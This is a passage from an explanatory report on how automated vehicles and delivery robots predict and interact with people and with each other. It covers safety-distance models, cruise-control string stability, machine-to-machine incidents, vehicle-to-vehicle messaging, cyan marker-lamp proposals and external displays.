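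Predicting each person's path more accurately would help, but Trautman and Krause argued that it would not solve the problem. In a dense enough crowd, no gap is wide enough to pass through, even for a robot that knows exactly where everyone is heading. People get through because others make room for them, so the robot needs to predict how people will respond to its own movement.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) reports 488 robot runs in a university cafeteria. A planner that did not account for people cooperating to make room for the robot behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner that did, so assuming that people would not give way did not make the robot safer.

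But a planner can wrongly assume cooperation, as Google's car did with the bus. A pedestrian in a cafeteria can sidestep a slow robot at the last moment, but a bus driver at 15 mph has much less time to react. How much cooperation a planner can safely assume depends on what the other party can do and how bad a collision would be if they did nothing.

### Setting limits on what to assume

One way to protect people from bad predictions is to require a safety margin based on the worst behaviour that can reasonably be expected of other road users, rather than on what they will probably do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed such a system in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their system, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), calculates how much room the car needs to avoid causing a crash under that assumption.

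For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum distance is

*d = vr + ½ar² + (v + ar)² ÷ (2b) − u² ÷ (2m)*

Here *v* is the follower's speed, *u* the leader's speed and *r* the follower's response time. The follower might accelerate at up to *a* before it responds, after which it brakes at no less than *b*. The leader might brake at up to *m*. The first two terms are the distance the follower covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the leader's braking distance. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

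Take two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The follower responds in 0.5 seconds, might accelerate at 2 m/s² in that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². If the leader can brake at 8 m/s², then

*d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m*

If the follower's software puts the leader's maximum braking at only 6 m/s², the last term becomes 33.3 m and the minimum distance falls to 32.0 m. The cars and the road are unchanged, so the 8 m difference comes entirely from the assumption about the leader's brakes.

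If that belief is wrong and the leader brakes at 8 m/s², a follower 32 m behind could hit the stationary leader at about 29 km/h in the worst case the formula allows for. The follower would usually avoid this by braking harder than 4 m/s², since most cars can brake much harder than that on a dry road. The wrong assumption therefore matters most when there is another problem, such as a wet road.

Always assuming the worst also has drawbacks. With the first set of values, the minimum distance is about 23 m when both cars are travelling at 50 km/h. Alhuraish and colleagues found that people who cut in ahead of Waymo cars at similar speeds left a median gap of 7.5 m. A car that kept to 23 m would have to drop back after a typical cut-in, and another driver might then move into the larger gap.

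RSS also depends on the car detecting and measuring its surroundings correctly. It could have helped with the articulated bus if the software had used the speed of the rear section, which the sensors could detect, and allowed for hard braking. It would not have kept Waymo's cars out of closed lanes, because a rule about following distance doesn't cover whether a car should be in the lane.

IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 by the engineering association IEEE, is meant to make such assumptions explicit. It lists the kinds of behaviour by other road users that a safety model must take into account, such as how hard the vehicle ahead might brake or how fast a pedestrian might move, so developers and regulators can check a system against a common list. It does not set the numbers, so one developer could assume that the car ahead brakes at no more than 6 m/s² and another could assume 8 m/s²,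 and both could follow the standard.

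## What happens when automated vehicles of unequal ability meet one another?

The best evidence comes from adaptive cruise control, a driver-assistance feature that keeps a set distance from the car ahead. In tests of seven 2018 models, every system turned small slowdowns into larger ones for the cars behind. Driverless cars have also bumped into other machines and blocked them, but the known cases are few and don't show how often this happens.

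### Why several makers are harder than one

A company with the only automated fleet in a city can run two copies of its own software in a simulation and see how they handle a narrow junction. It normally can't do this with a rival's software. It has to predict what the rival's cars will do from recordings of how they drove, or treat them as if a human were driving. Either approach could be badly wrong, since cars from different makers drive differently. For example, Lyft's test cars were more hesitant than Waymo's at stop signs.

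The number of possible pairings also grows quickly. With *n* versions of driving software on the road, there are *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2 pairings, including each version with itself. If four companies are each halfway through an update, there are eight versions on the road and 36 possible pairings.

Software updates also make old recordings misleading. Suppose company A's recordings show that company B's cars give way in 99% of merges, so A's cars always go first. B then releases an update, after which its cars give way in only 80% of merges. Until A notices, the share of merges in which both cars try to go rises from 1% to 20%. Emergency braking would prevent most of the resulting collisions, but the rest could happen even though each company's software passes its own tests.

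A change to gentler driving can also lead other vehicles to make wrong predictions. Zoox told NHTSA that one of its vehicles had wrongly predicted a collision and braked unnecessarily hard, and in July 2024 it informed the agency of a pending software update. A rival's prediction software trained on how Zoox cars drove before the update might keep predicting hard braking that no longer happens. Waymo's federal crash reports can include the software version, but other cars on the street can't detect it.

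### How a small slowdown grows

A line of cars is string stable if a change in speed at the front does not grow as it passes from car to car. When it does grow, the cause is usually delay. If the lead car slows slightly, the gap behind it shrinks before the second car responds, so the second car has to drop below the leader's new speed to reopen the gap. The third car then faces a bigger slowdown than the second did.

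Suppose each car slows by 1.2 times as much as the car ahead of it. If the leader slows by 2 m/s, the next five cars slow by 2.4, 2.9, 3.5, 4.1 and 5.0 m/s. The tenth car behind the leader slows by more than 12 m/s, or about 45 km/h.

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven models from two makes over more than 1,200 miles. Each car followed a lead car through a series of planned speed changes. The researchers couldn't inspect the software, so they fitted an equation to each car's behaviour:

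*acceleration = k₁ × (gap − s₀ − h × own speed) + k₂ × (leader's speed − own speed)*

Here *s₀* is the gap the system keeps at a standstill, and *h* is the extra time gap it keeps when moving. The number *k₁* sets how strongly the system corrects the distance, and *k₂* sets how strongly it responds to a difference in speed. The full version adds a sensor delay, which ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 seconds.

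Without any delay, a line of identical cars obeying this equation is string stable only if

*k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2*

With the fitted values, the left-hand side is between 0.3 and 0.9 for every car at both its shortest and longest following settings. Delay makes the condition stricter. Gunter and colleagues included the delay in their own analysis and found all seven cars string unstable at both settings.

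The condition is awkward to meet. One of the cars, a full-size sedan, had an *h* of 0.82 seconds at its shortest setting. With the same responses and no delay, it would need an *h* of about 2.5 seconds to be string stable. At 50 mph, this would increase the gap from about 26 m to 64 m, and other drivers would probably cut in. The car could instead respond more strongly to differences in speed, but that may make the ride less comfortable.

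The researchers then put seven of these sedans in a line behind a lead car travelling at 50 mph, all at the shortest following setting. When the lead car slowed to 44 mph, each sedan braked harder than the one in front. The 6 mph drop in speed grew to 25 mph by the last sedan, a factor of about 1.23 per car. That sedan fell below 25 mph, where its cruise control switches off, so its driver had to take over just as the car was slowing most sharply.

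The fitted equation had predicted a dip of only 21 mph for the last car, so it may understate the instability. It also suggests that the seven models differ greatly. In simulations of the same slowdown, lines of up to 15 cars of one hybrid hatchback model kept going. In lines of more than four cars of one mid-size SUV model at its shortest setting, the cruise control switched off or the gap closed completely. Real cars also have emergency braking, which the simulations left out. A driver who joins the back of a line can't tell which kind it is.

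Every car in the real line was the same model, so the test doesn't show what happens when models are mixed. If the factors multiply, one car that shrinks dips in speed can help every car behind it. In the earlier example, replacing one of the five followers with a car that shrinks dips to 0.6 of their size would make the last car slow by 2.5 m/s instead of 5.0 m/s. Gunter and colleagues cite an experiment on a ring-shaped track in which a single automated car eliminated stop-and-go waves.

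Human drivers also amplify slowdowns, and Gunter and colleagues left the comparison with them for later work, so these results don't show that cruise control makes traffic worse. An earlier paper, *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019), tested a 2015 luxury electric car and also found it string unstable, but lines of moderate length still damped some disturbances. Newer systems may do better than either generation, and a driverless taxi runs very different software from a Level 1 feature. Still, a taxi, like any car, can follow the one ahead without ever coming close to hitting it and make things harder for the cars behind.

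### Collisions and standoffs between machines

On 27 December 2024, a Waymo turning right on a green light in Los Angeles hit a delivery robot that was crossing against a red hand signal. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, copied in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the robot stopped partway across, and the Waymo began its turn into another lane. The robot then started moving again, and the front of the Waymo hit it at 4 mph.

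This resembles what happened to the family at the kerb. TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024) adds that Waymo's software had identified the robot as an inanimate object, although the car braked hard before the impact. The car may have begun to turn because its software predicted that the robot would stay still, as a traffic cone would. But a person was supervising the robot remotely, as is standard when it crosses a junction, and may have helped to restart it. Waymo reported that both machines were damaged, while TechCrunch reported that neither was.

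Cars from the same company can get in each other's way too. In December 2025, a Waymo that was apparently pulling out of a driveway in San Francisco made slight contact with another Waymo facing uphill, and the two blocked a third (Zhou, 2025, *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*). Other cars began to queue, and a video appears to show an employee arriving to deal with the situation (Hoodline, 2025). Two human drivers would probably have checked for damage and reversed. Stopping after contact is a sensible rule for one car, but the road stays blocked when all three cars stop.

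The clearest example involving rival companies is a near miss in Austin in February 2026. *Tesla Driverless Robotaxi Avoids Collision With Waymo* (Shaikh, 2026) reports that a Tesla taxi swerved to avoid an oncoming Waymo that was turning onto the road and appeared to cross the yellow lines. The evidence is a video shared by an influencer, who credited the Tesla with detecting the Waymo early. The video shows the Tesla handling one unusual turn, but not what its software had predicted or how close the cars would have come if it hadn't swerved.

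Some crashes between automated cars have little to do with how they judge each other. In Mesa, Arizona, in June 2025, a passenger opened the door of a moving Waymo and the door hit the mirror of a stopped one, according to another crash report from Platform Aeronaut. In Phoenix on 16 November 2026, a fast-moving car hit a stopped Waymo and pushed it into a second one, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis*. Three people went to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries. Wong (2026) gives the police account in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*. A simple count of crashes involving two automated cars would include both the Mesa and Phoenix crashes.

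This record is too sparse to estimate any rate from, and the shortage of serious cases is only slightly reassuring, because automated cars from different companies have rarely met. If two companies each had 0.02% of the traffic, as driverless Waymos did in the IIHS study, and vehicles met at random, about one meeting in 12.5 million would be between the two companies' cars. If each had 10%, it would be one in 50. Real fleets concentrate in the same few districts, so these meetings are more common today than the first estimate suggests, but a problem that is rare now could still become common as fleets grow. Near misses and standoffs will probably become public only if someone films them.

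### Robots on the pavement

Delivery robots are far slower and smaller than cars, and they spend most of their time among pedestrians. In their worst recent crash, in Tallinn on 26 October 2026, a Starship robot entered a crossing on a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, but the bus hit the robot, and standing passengers fell. The city's transport company said up to nine people were injured, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*.

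Starship said the robot misread the signal because of the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. The company rerouted its robots away from the junction while it investigated. A robot that reads signals well in daylight may be much worse at reading them at that corner after dark, and a bus driver has no way of knowing this.

Robots can also cause trouble by all doing the same thing at once, even if it would be harmless for one robot to do it. In Chicago in late August 2026, a deployment error made several Coco robots reroute simultaneously as they left their station, and they clogged the pavement (ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026)).

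An Arizona woman has sued a food delivery company, alleging that its robot struck her repeatedly, and a New Jersey cyclist plans to sue over another alleged collision, according to *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026). Without figures for how far delivery robots travel, we can't tell from these cases whether the robots are more or less dangerous than, for example, bicycles on the pavement.

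### What machines could tell one another

Vehicles could avoid some of this guesswork by exchanging radio messages. SAE International sorts this kind of cooperation into four classes in its standard J3216.

In Class A, a vehicle or roadside device shares its status, such as its position and speed, and what it detects around it. FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary based on the standard's 2021 edition, gives the example of a roadside unit that alerts cars that a pedestrian is approaching a crossing. These messages reveal a little about the sender's competence. If a van reports the cyclist beside it, a car behind can infer that the van has detected the cyclist. But if the van doesn't report the cyclist, it may have missed them or may not send that kind of information.

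Class B messages share an intention, such as a planned lane change. According to FAME's *Intent-sharing cooperation* (2025), they can reach vehicles that can't detect the sender's lights. A receiver can compare each plan with what the sender then does and, over many messages, work out how reliably the sender carries out its plans. That record doesn't show whether the plans are safe. In a Level 1 or 2 car, the human driver may also override the plans.

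In Class C, systems seek agreement by proposing plans and accepting or rejecting them. This could settle which goes first when two cautious cars are waiting for each other. An acceptance shows that the other system received the proposal and has the authority to cooperate, but FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025) warns that the system may still not follow the plan. Class C excludes cars with a human driver.

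In Class D, a vehicle follows instructions from a source such as a road authority or its own fleet's control centre. FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025) explains that this relies on a prior understanding that the vehicle will obey in particular circumstances. A road authority might, for example, order automated cars out of a lane that a road crew has closed. A car that obeys has shown only that it can follow that order. Class D is at an early stage in practice. SAE's *J3256_202403 Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes a roadside system that directs merging vehicles, along with a procedure for testing the concept in simulation and on test tracks.

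None of the four definitions requires a sender to state how hard it can brake or which conditions it can handle, although a status message could include both.

Messages could also help with string stability. If a car shares both its own speed and the speed of the vehicle ahead of it, the car behind can start to slow before the car it is following does. Gunter and colleagues cite experiments in which connected cruise control achieved string stability, but no car on the market offered connected cruise control in 2019.

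### False messages and missing ones

Because messages can be unreliable, the standard does not make safety depend on them. Receivers don't have to act on a shared intention, and every vehicle must drive competently whatever the others do. The current edition, SAE's *J3216_202504 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), adds that it should not be read as suggesting that automated driving needs such cooperation to be safe.

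This principle is sound, but it's harder to follow when cars use messages to save time or space. In the earlier example of two cars at 72 km/h, a wrong assumption about the leader's brakes cut the follower's minimum distance by 8 m. If the leader broadcasts that wrong figure and the follower moves closer, the follower's own sensors can't restore the lost margin. A car that uses messages only to become more careful avoids this problem. It may still brake for a pedestrian who isn't there, and in a string-unstable line the cars behind would brake harder still.

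When a vehicle receives no radio message from another, it can't tell whether the other vehicle has no radio, a broken one or nothing to report. The safe response is to treat that vehicle like any other and rely on sensors, so the benefits of radio messages depend on how many vehicles are equipped to send them.

Few vehicles can currently communicate with one another. China has the most ambitious programme, with more than 11,000 roadside units, but only about 4% of its vehicles were equipped to communicate in 2025, according to TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026). If vehicles met at random, both would be equipped in about one meeting in 600. TechInsights forecasts that about 25% of vehicles will be equipped by 2030, depending partly on government mandates, which would raise the share of meetings where both are equipped to one in 16.

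The US Department of Transportation published a plan in 2024 to speed up deployment of the technology. An older forecast in Microwave Journal, however, was that only 16% of North American vehicles built in 2030 would have it, because there was no mandate and little radio spectrum. VSI Labs' *Cooperative Driving Automation* (2023) found that American automated-driving companies were doing little to include it in their tests.

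Two vehicles equipped to communicate still can't exchange messages directly if one uses a cellular protocol and the other uses an older one based on Wi-Fi. ABI Research's *New Vehicle Shipments with V2X by Technology* (2025) reports that 82% of the units shipped in 2025 used the cellular protocol, which is common in China, while Europe has mostly used the Wi-Fi one.

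## Should automated vehicles be marked so that others can recognise them?

A lamp could show everyone nearby that software is driving, even if they have no radio and cannot see the driver's seat. Police officers would find this useful and pedestrians probably would too, but nobody has shown that it prevents crashes. In a road experiment in Maryland, other drivers stared for a long time at a car labelled as self-driving, but they followed it and cut in ahead of it about as closely as before. US regulators proposed a standard lamp in October 2026. Companies could choose whether to fit it, so people could not be sure that a car without one had a human driver.

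### A car covered in signs

*Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions* (Jenness, Benedick and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment for NHTSA with a Cadillac CT6. The car looked ordinary on some trips and on others had large signs reading "self-driving" and "automated vehicle", a roof pod, and an illuminated panel at the back of the pod that read either "Automation ON" or "Automation OFF". The car was never actually automated. Its Super Cruise system is Level 2 driver assistance, so the researcher at the wheel had to watch the road throughout.

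The researcher drove in two styles. In the "automated" style, Super Cruise steered and kept to the speed limit while the researcher kept their hands out of sight. In the manual style, the researcher held the wheel high up, let the speed vary by about 5 mph and drove up to 5 mph over the limit to match the traffic. The team made eight trips with each of the six combinations of three appearances and two styles, for a total of 48.

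The car mostly stayed in the right-hand lane. An observer behind tinted rear windows watched 3,758 drivers pass on the left, while sensors tracked the vehicles ahead and behind. The percentages in the table are calculated from the team's counts and combine the two driving styles. Drivers counted as tailgating if they stayed less than 1 second behind the car for at least 20 seconds, and as cutting in closely if they left a gap of less than 0.6 seconds (about 16 m at 60 mph).

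| Response | No signs | "Automation OFF" | "Automation ON" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing drivers who looked at the car for over 2 seconds | 2.9% | 28.4% | 30.8% |
| Passing drivers who looked surprised | 0.1% | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| Passing drivers who moved a lane further away | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| Following vehicles that tailgated | 11.1% | 14.1% | 10.2% |
| Vehicles entering the lane ahead that cut in closely | 11.8% | 12.7% | 14.3% |

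The signs made long glances about ten times as common. At 60 mph a car travels 54 m in 2 seconds, and Jenness and colleagues cite earlier research that linked glances of this length away from the road ahead to a higher crash risk. People in 28 passing vehicles, including some drivers, also appeared to photograph or film the car, in every case when it had signs.

The observer judged the glances by eye and knew which signs were showing. The team had planned to have the glances coded from video by people who didn't know, but the cameras couldn't capture the drivers clearly enough. Bias is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference, though, and the video did show that people passed more slowly when the car had signs. Passing cars stayed in the side camera's view for 5.5 to 6.0 seconds on average, compared with about 4.5 seconds when the car had no signs. At that ratio, a driver who would normally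 have passed the Cadillac at 10 mph above its speed would have passed at about 8 mph above it.

Passing drivers were also nearly twice as likely to move a lane further away from the labelled car. This was partly because they passed it more slowly, which gave them more time to change lanes while on camera. But they were on camera for only about a quarter longer, so some were probably keeping their distance.

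### Cut-ins and tailgating

If drivers exploited cars they believed to be automated, we would expect more close cut-ins ahead of the Cadillac when it was labelled. With the "ON" and "OFF" trips combined, 13.5% of the vehicles entering its lane cut in closely, compared with 11.8% when it looked ordinary. The tailgating rates were 12.2% with a label and 11.1% without. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the experiment could have missed a modest effect, since the 95% interval for cut-ins runs from about 2 percentage points fewer with a label to 5 points more.

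Drivers tailgated significantly less when the panel read "ON" than when it read "OFF". Jenness and colleagues infer that people responded to the panel's meaning, since the car looked equally strange in both conditions. The evidence is weak, however, because the team made three such comparisons for tailgating, and the usual correction for multiple comparisons would require a p-value below 0.017, while this one was 0.022. The tests also treated every driver as independent, although drivers on the road during the same trip were affected by the same traffic conditions.

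The ordinary car's figure, 11.1%, is closer to the "ON" figure than to the "OFF" one. If the panel had any effect, "OFF" may have attracted tailgaters, rather than "ON" deterring them. A car labelled both "self-driving" and "Automation OFF" is puzzling, and some drivers may have moved closer to work it out.

The team couldn't put the signs on and take them off between trips, so it made half of the trips without signs first, then all of the trips with signs, then the other half without. This order cancels out any steady change over the period, such as gradually increasing traffic, but not something that happened only in the middle. The comparison between "ON" and "OFF" avoids this problem because all of those trips fell in the middle block.

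Novelty is a bigger concern. The data are from 2019, when nobody was testing automated vehicles in the Washington area, and most of the drivers had probably never encountered one. Many would presumably have stared at any car covered in odd lettering. Jenness and colleagues suggest testing signs unrelated to automation, which would show how much of the effect is due to the message. In a city where driverless taxis are common, a label would probably attract far fewer stares, but it might have effects that take time to develop, such as people learning to take advantage of the cars.

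### The label or the driving?

It took a label to make other drivers stare at the Cadillac, and they hardly seemed to notice its driving style. When it had no signs, 17 of 612 passing drivers took a long look at it in the manual style and 18 of 588 in the automated style, even though the automated style hid the researcher's hands. Freeway cruising is a weak test of driving style, though, because a car that stays in its lane at a constant speed gives other drivers little to notice. The awkward pauses that Barry Brown observed happened at four-way stops.

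An automated car's driving style can affect other drivers even when they don't know the car is automated. In a simulator experiment by Aramrattana, Fu and Selpi, which Reddy and colleagues review, the automated cars looked like all the others but kept longer gaps and changed lanes less. On the main motorway, people's average headway rose from 3.0 to 3.5 seconds among these cars. Near the on-ramps it fell from 2.3 to 1.3 seconds, possibly because the right-hand lane was more congested in that scenario. Reddy and colleagues also describe a simulator study by Razmi Rad and colleagues with a lane reserved for automated cars, which in effect marks them all. Drivers' headway was only 0.058 seconds shorter in the lane beside it than in the lane furthest away, a difference of less than 2 m at motorway speed.

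Labels have a less consistent effect on distance. In Reddy and colleagues' own simulator and in the Dutch test with the Prius, people accepted slightly less room around a car that looked automated, but in Maryland some drivers moved away. The split between believers and sceptics in the Chinese field test suggests that this may be because people react to a label according to the opinion they already have of the technology.

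Reddy and colleagues found two traffic simulation studies that gave human drivers a different following distance behind automated cars, and both assumed that drivers would leave more room. One used a gap of 2.4 seconds instead of 1.8, and the other added up to 10 m. This assumption makes sense only if drivers can recognise an automated car and are wary of it.

People seem to respond to both an automated car's label and its driving style. A conspicuous label changes where they look, but its effect on how close they drive is small and varies between groups. The car's driving style affects how people follow it whether or not they know it is automated.

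### The American proposal

NHTSA announced its lamp proposal on 23 October 2026. The lamps would be cyan, a green-blue that stands out from the red, amber and white of existing car lights. According to Claims Journal's *Green-Blue Lights on the Road Could Soon Mean a Driverless Car* (2026), the agency wants to help the police and other road users tell self-driving cars from human-driven ones. It also wants to prevent companies from using different designs, which could confuse or distract people.

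A car could show the lamps only while an automated system is driving and nobody inside is expected to watch the road. Potter explains in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* that they would have to go off as soon as a person is expected to monitor the driving again. A private Tesla running Full Self-Driving (Supervised) could therefore never light them, however little its owner was doing. It seems that a test car with a safety driver who has to keep watch could not light them either, even though its software may be less proven than a commercial taxi's.

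Under the proposal, each car would have four to eight cyan lamps, with one or two at the front, at the rear and on each side, all at least 15 inches above the ground. They would shine steadily and switch on and off together. If the front or rear had only one lamp, it would sit on the car's centreline. Manufacturers couldn't add more cyan lights along the body.

The lamps would be optional. EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps When Occupants Aren't Expected to Monitor* (2026) reports that NHTSA has not quantified any safety benefit and believes it has too little information to require lamps on all automated vehicles. That is a fair reading of the evidence, and the Maryland experiment wouldn't have changed it. NHTSA also expects the lamps to add no regulatory costs, which is unsurprising for a voluntary measure. It asked for comments by 25 November, and such rules often take several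 more months to become final.

### Standards and rules elsewhere

NHTSA based the specifications partly on a voluntary standard from SAE International, the engineering body that also defines the automation levels. The standard, *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025), gives guidelines for how the lamps should perform, where they should go and when they should switch on. Its first version dates from May 2019, four years before the tests to which Potter traces NHTSA's idea. In those tests, Mercedes-Benz tried turquoise lights on cars with Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, in California and Nevada between 2023 and 2025.

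Potter adds that China is studying ways to identify highly automated cars. Experts in the United Nations vehicle forum are drafting a regulation on marker lamps for countries that apply UN vehicle rules, including EU countries. They have not settled whether the lamps should be compulsory. The June version of *ADS marker lamps* (2026), by GTB, an international group of vehicle-lighting specialists, would have required front and rear lamps on cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers. It would have made side lamps compulsory or optional depending on the vehicle's length.

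By 7 September the specialists had retreated from this. The new version of GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026) covers lamps only "if fitted", and tentatively allows for a possible ban on their use. A paper with the same date, UNECE's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), argues for lamp requirements because they would improve public acceptance, help with traffic management and enforcement, and let emergency vehicles pass smoothly, but it does not list crash prevention as a reason.

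The American and UN documents agree on the colour and steady light but differ in details that matter to a manufacturer. The June draft allowed lamps as low as 250 mm, while the American minimum is about 380 mm. Under the September paper, a lamp could share a housing with the turn signal as long as the marker goes dark on the side that is signalling, whereas NHTSA wants the lamps kept visually separate from other lights. The September paper would also make side lamps optional, but a company that chose to fit lamps in the United States would need them on both sides. A design that followed the stricter rule each time could probably meet all the requirements, but a lamp designed only for Europe might not be legal in the United States.

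### What people could do with the information

Regardless of crash figures, one argument for marking is that pedestrians and other drivers have not agreed to share the road with automated vehicles. With a lamp on the vehicle, they would at least know when they are doing so, and anyone who distrusts the technology could leave more room or wait for the next gap in traffic.

Police also need to recognise automated vehicles. An officer who sees a person behind the wheel watching a film can't tell from outside whether the car is a Level 3 vehicle, in which this may be allowed, or a Level 2 one, in which it is dangerous. A lamp would let the officer tell, but only if the person inside can't control it. Otherwise a driver could switch it on and pick up a phone. The June UN draft therefore prohibited manual switching and had the lamps come on automatically in fully automated mode.

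A lamp marking a car as automated would also warn police officers and road workers directing traffic that the car might not recognise their hand signals. Waymo's recall over police hand signals shows that this can happen. An officer would still need another way to stop the car.

For other road users, the main benefit would be more accurate expectations. If the car that stopped beside the family of four had shown a cyan lamp, and they had known what it meant, they might have realised that waving was pointless. They still wouldn't have known whether it was waiting for them, because that would take a different kind of display, one that signals what the car will do next.

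### Exploitation, distraction and blame

The usual objection to marking automated cars is that it makes them easier to take advantage of. Lamps might have that effect and still reduce the injuries that result. In the earlier worked example, stepping out was worth the risk only for a pedestrian who was nearly certain that the car was automated. A lamp reserved for automated driving could provide that certainty, but it would also make the pedestrian much less likely to step out in front of a human-driven car by mistake, which was the larger danger.

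This depends on almost no human-driven cars carrying lookalike equipment. In the same example, even a tiny share of such cars was enough to make stepping into the road not worth the risk. If cyan lamps became fashionable among car enthusiasts, pedestrians who relied on them would be worse off than if the lamps did not exist.

The Maryland results are mildly reassuring about drivers, since there was no large increase in cut-ins. They don't cover pedestrians, because there were none on those freeways. They are also the best evidence for the second objection, that marking distracts people. The figure of 30% is probably much too high for small lamps, which should attract less attention than a car covered in lettering, and even less once they are familiar. Lamps could still be a hazard, because a driver who looks at one for 2 seconds is not watching the car in front.

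A more serious weakness is that the lamp looks the same on every automated vehicle. Suppose 90% of the marked cars in a city belong to a company whose cars fail to yield once in 10,000 encounters, and the other 10% belong to a newcomer whose cars fail once in 100. A marked car chosen at random then fails about once in 900 encounters, 11 times as often as the better company's cars. Pedestrians who learned to trust the lamp from the better company's cars would trust the newcomer's cars far too much. The lamp can therefore help people trust each car the right amount only if the marked cars are about equally reliable or people can also tell the companies apart.

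Marking might also change who gets the blame. After a crash, a company could argue that the lamp was on and that the other driver should have been more careful. British law on learner drivers is a good precedent for rejecting that argument. The red L on a learner's car is meant to make other drivers more patient, but the learner is still legally required to drive as carefully as anyone else. Regulators could make clear that cyan lamps don't lower the standard for automated vehicles either, before the first such case reaches a court.

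### What an unmarked car would mean

If the lamps are optional, a car without one could have a human driver, a driver-assistance system under supervision, or an automated system whose maker decided against lamps. How likely the last possibility is depends on how many companies take part. If a share *a* of the cars on a street are driving themselves and a share *m* of those show lamps, then

*chance that an unmarked car is automated = a(1 − m) ÷ (1 − am)*

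If 10 of every 100 cars drive themselves and none has a lamp to mark it, the chance that an unmarked car is automated is 10%. If half of the automated cars have lamps, the chance falls to about 5% (5 of 95 unmarked cars). If nine in ten have them, it falls to about 1% (1 of 91).

As more automated cars have marker lamps, people will reasonably start to assume that a car without one has a human driver, and they will usually be right. But when they meet an unmarked automated car, they may wave it on, or wait for eye contact from someone in the driver's seat who is only a passenger. Even if few of a city's unmarked cars are automated, the share can be much higher in some places. If a company that doesn't use lamps sends most of its taxis to one railway station, perhaps 30% of the unmarked cars there will be automated.

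A lamp that goes out when the person in the car is asked to pay attention creates a similar problem. That person may have spent several minutes doing something else, so extra room could help, but anyone who didn't see the lamp go out sees only an ordinary unmarked car.

If marking is voluntary, the companies whose cars are hardest to recognise may have the least reason to adopt it. A marker lamp would add little to Waymo's taxis, which already stand out because of their roof sensors. It would be more useful on Tesla's Model Y taxis, but if Tesla believes that other drivers take advantage of automated cars, it will prefer its taxis to blend in.

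Making the lamps compulsory would remove this choice. An unlit lamp would then mean that someone in the car was responsible for watching the road, unless the lamp had failed. If regulators conclude that people need to know who is driving, this is a strong reason to require the lamps, at least on models that people also drive themselves.

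## Do external displays help people judge what a vehicle will do?

External displays help people judge what a vehicle will do in virtual reality, as long as the display is accurate. When an automated car signals that it is yielding, people trust it more and often step out sooner. In one experiment, though, the car signalled that it was yielding but drove past without slowing, and about a third of the participants were on the road when it did. There is less evidence from real streets, where many pedestrians may not notice a display.

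### What a display can tell people

An external display, which researchers call an external human–machine interface (eHMI), uses lights, text or symbols to show people outside a vehicle its state or what it will do. Some messages require more to be true than others before people can safely rely on them.

| Message | Example | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| State | "Automated driving on" | The car's current mode |
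| Intention | "Stopping" | The car's plan, and its ability to carry it out |
| Awareness | "Pedestrian detected" | The car's detection of that particular person |
| Advice | "Cross now" | The car's plan and what everyone else nearby will do |

A marker lamp shows only the vehicle's state. A message that the car has detected someone gives little indication of what it will do next, since it may not plan to stop.

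Advice such as "cross now" is the riskiest message to display because a car can't control other traffic. Suppose an automated car is 99.99% certain to stop, and a human driver who gives way 95% of the time is approaching in the next lane. A display reading "stopping" would be right 99.99% of the time, but one reading "cross now" would be right only about 95% of the time. A pedestrian may also follow advice meant for somebody else, as de Winter and Dodou (2022) explain in *External human–machine interfaces*.

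One argument for displays that tell pedestrians what to do is that people understand the word "WALK" at once but have to learn what a pulsing light means. Pedestrian traffic lights also give instructions, but they show other traffic a red light at the same time, which a car can't do. Short messages can also be ambiguous. In experiments, "GO" has confused people because it could mean that they should go or that the car is about to.

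### What 620 publications agree on

In *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026) analysed 620 publications from 2014 to 2025, along with patents, concept cars, working vehicles and regulations. They found broad agreement that displays should use simple visual cues to show the car's state and intention, without telling people what to do. Researchers still disagree about text, colour and sound, and about whether cars need displays at all.

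Few of the more elaborate display concepts are in use. The 29 passenger-car concepts in the review included smiles, moving eyes and crossings projected onto the road. The ten designs that companies had put into use on passenger vehicles generally used lights and basic sounds. Regulators have dealt mainly with lamps and colours.

Tran and colleagues see this narrowing as progress towards safe and usable designs. That may be partly right, but simple lights are also cheap and fit more easily within existing rules, so their persistence doesn't show that people understand them best. Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon (2026), in *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces*, scored several designs with a 223-question checklist and favoured text combined with deliberately designed movements. Their score also covers cost and ease of standardisation, so it doesn't show which design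 prevents the most mistakes.

Tran and colleagues considered a meta-analysis, which would have combined the experiments into an average effect, but judged it infeasible because measures with the same name often captured different things, settings ranged from virtual reality to public roads, and some papers left out effect sizes. Averaging the answers about trust, for example, would mix opinions about different things. In one of the three experiments described below, researchers asked people whether they trusted the car's "behavior and appearance", in another whether they trusted and could rely on "the system", and in the third about the display and the car separately.

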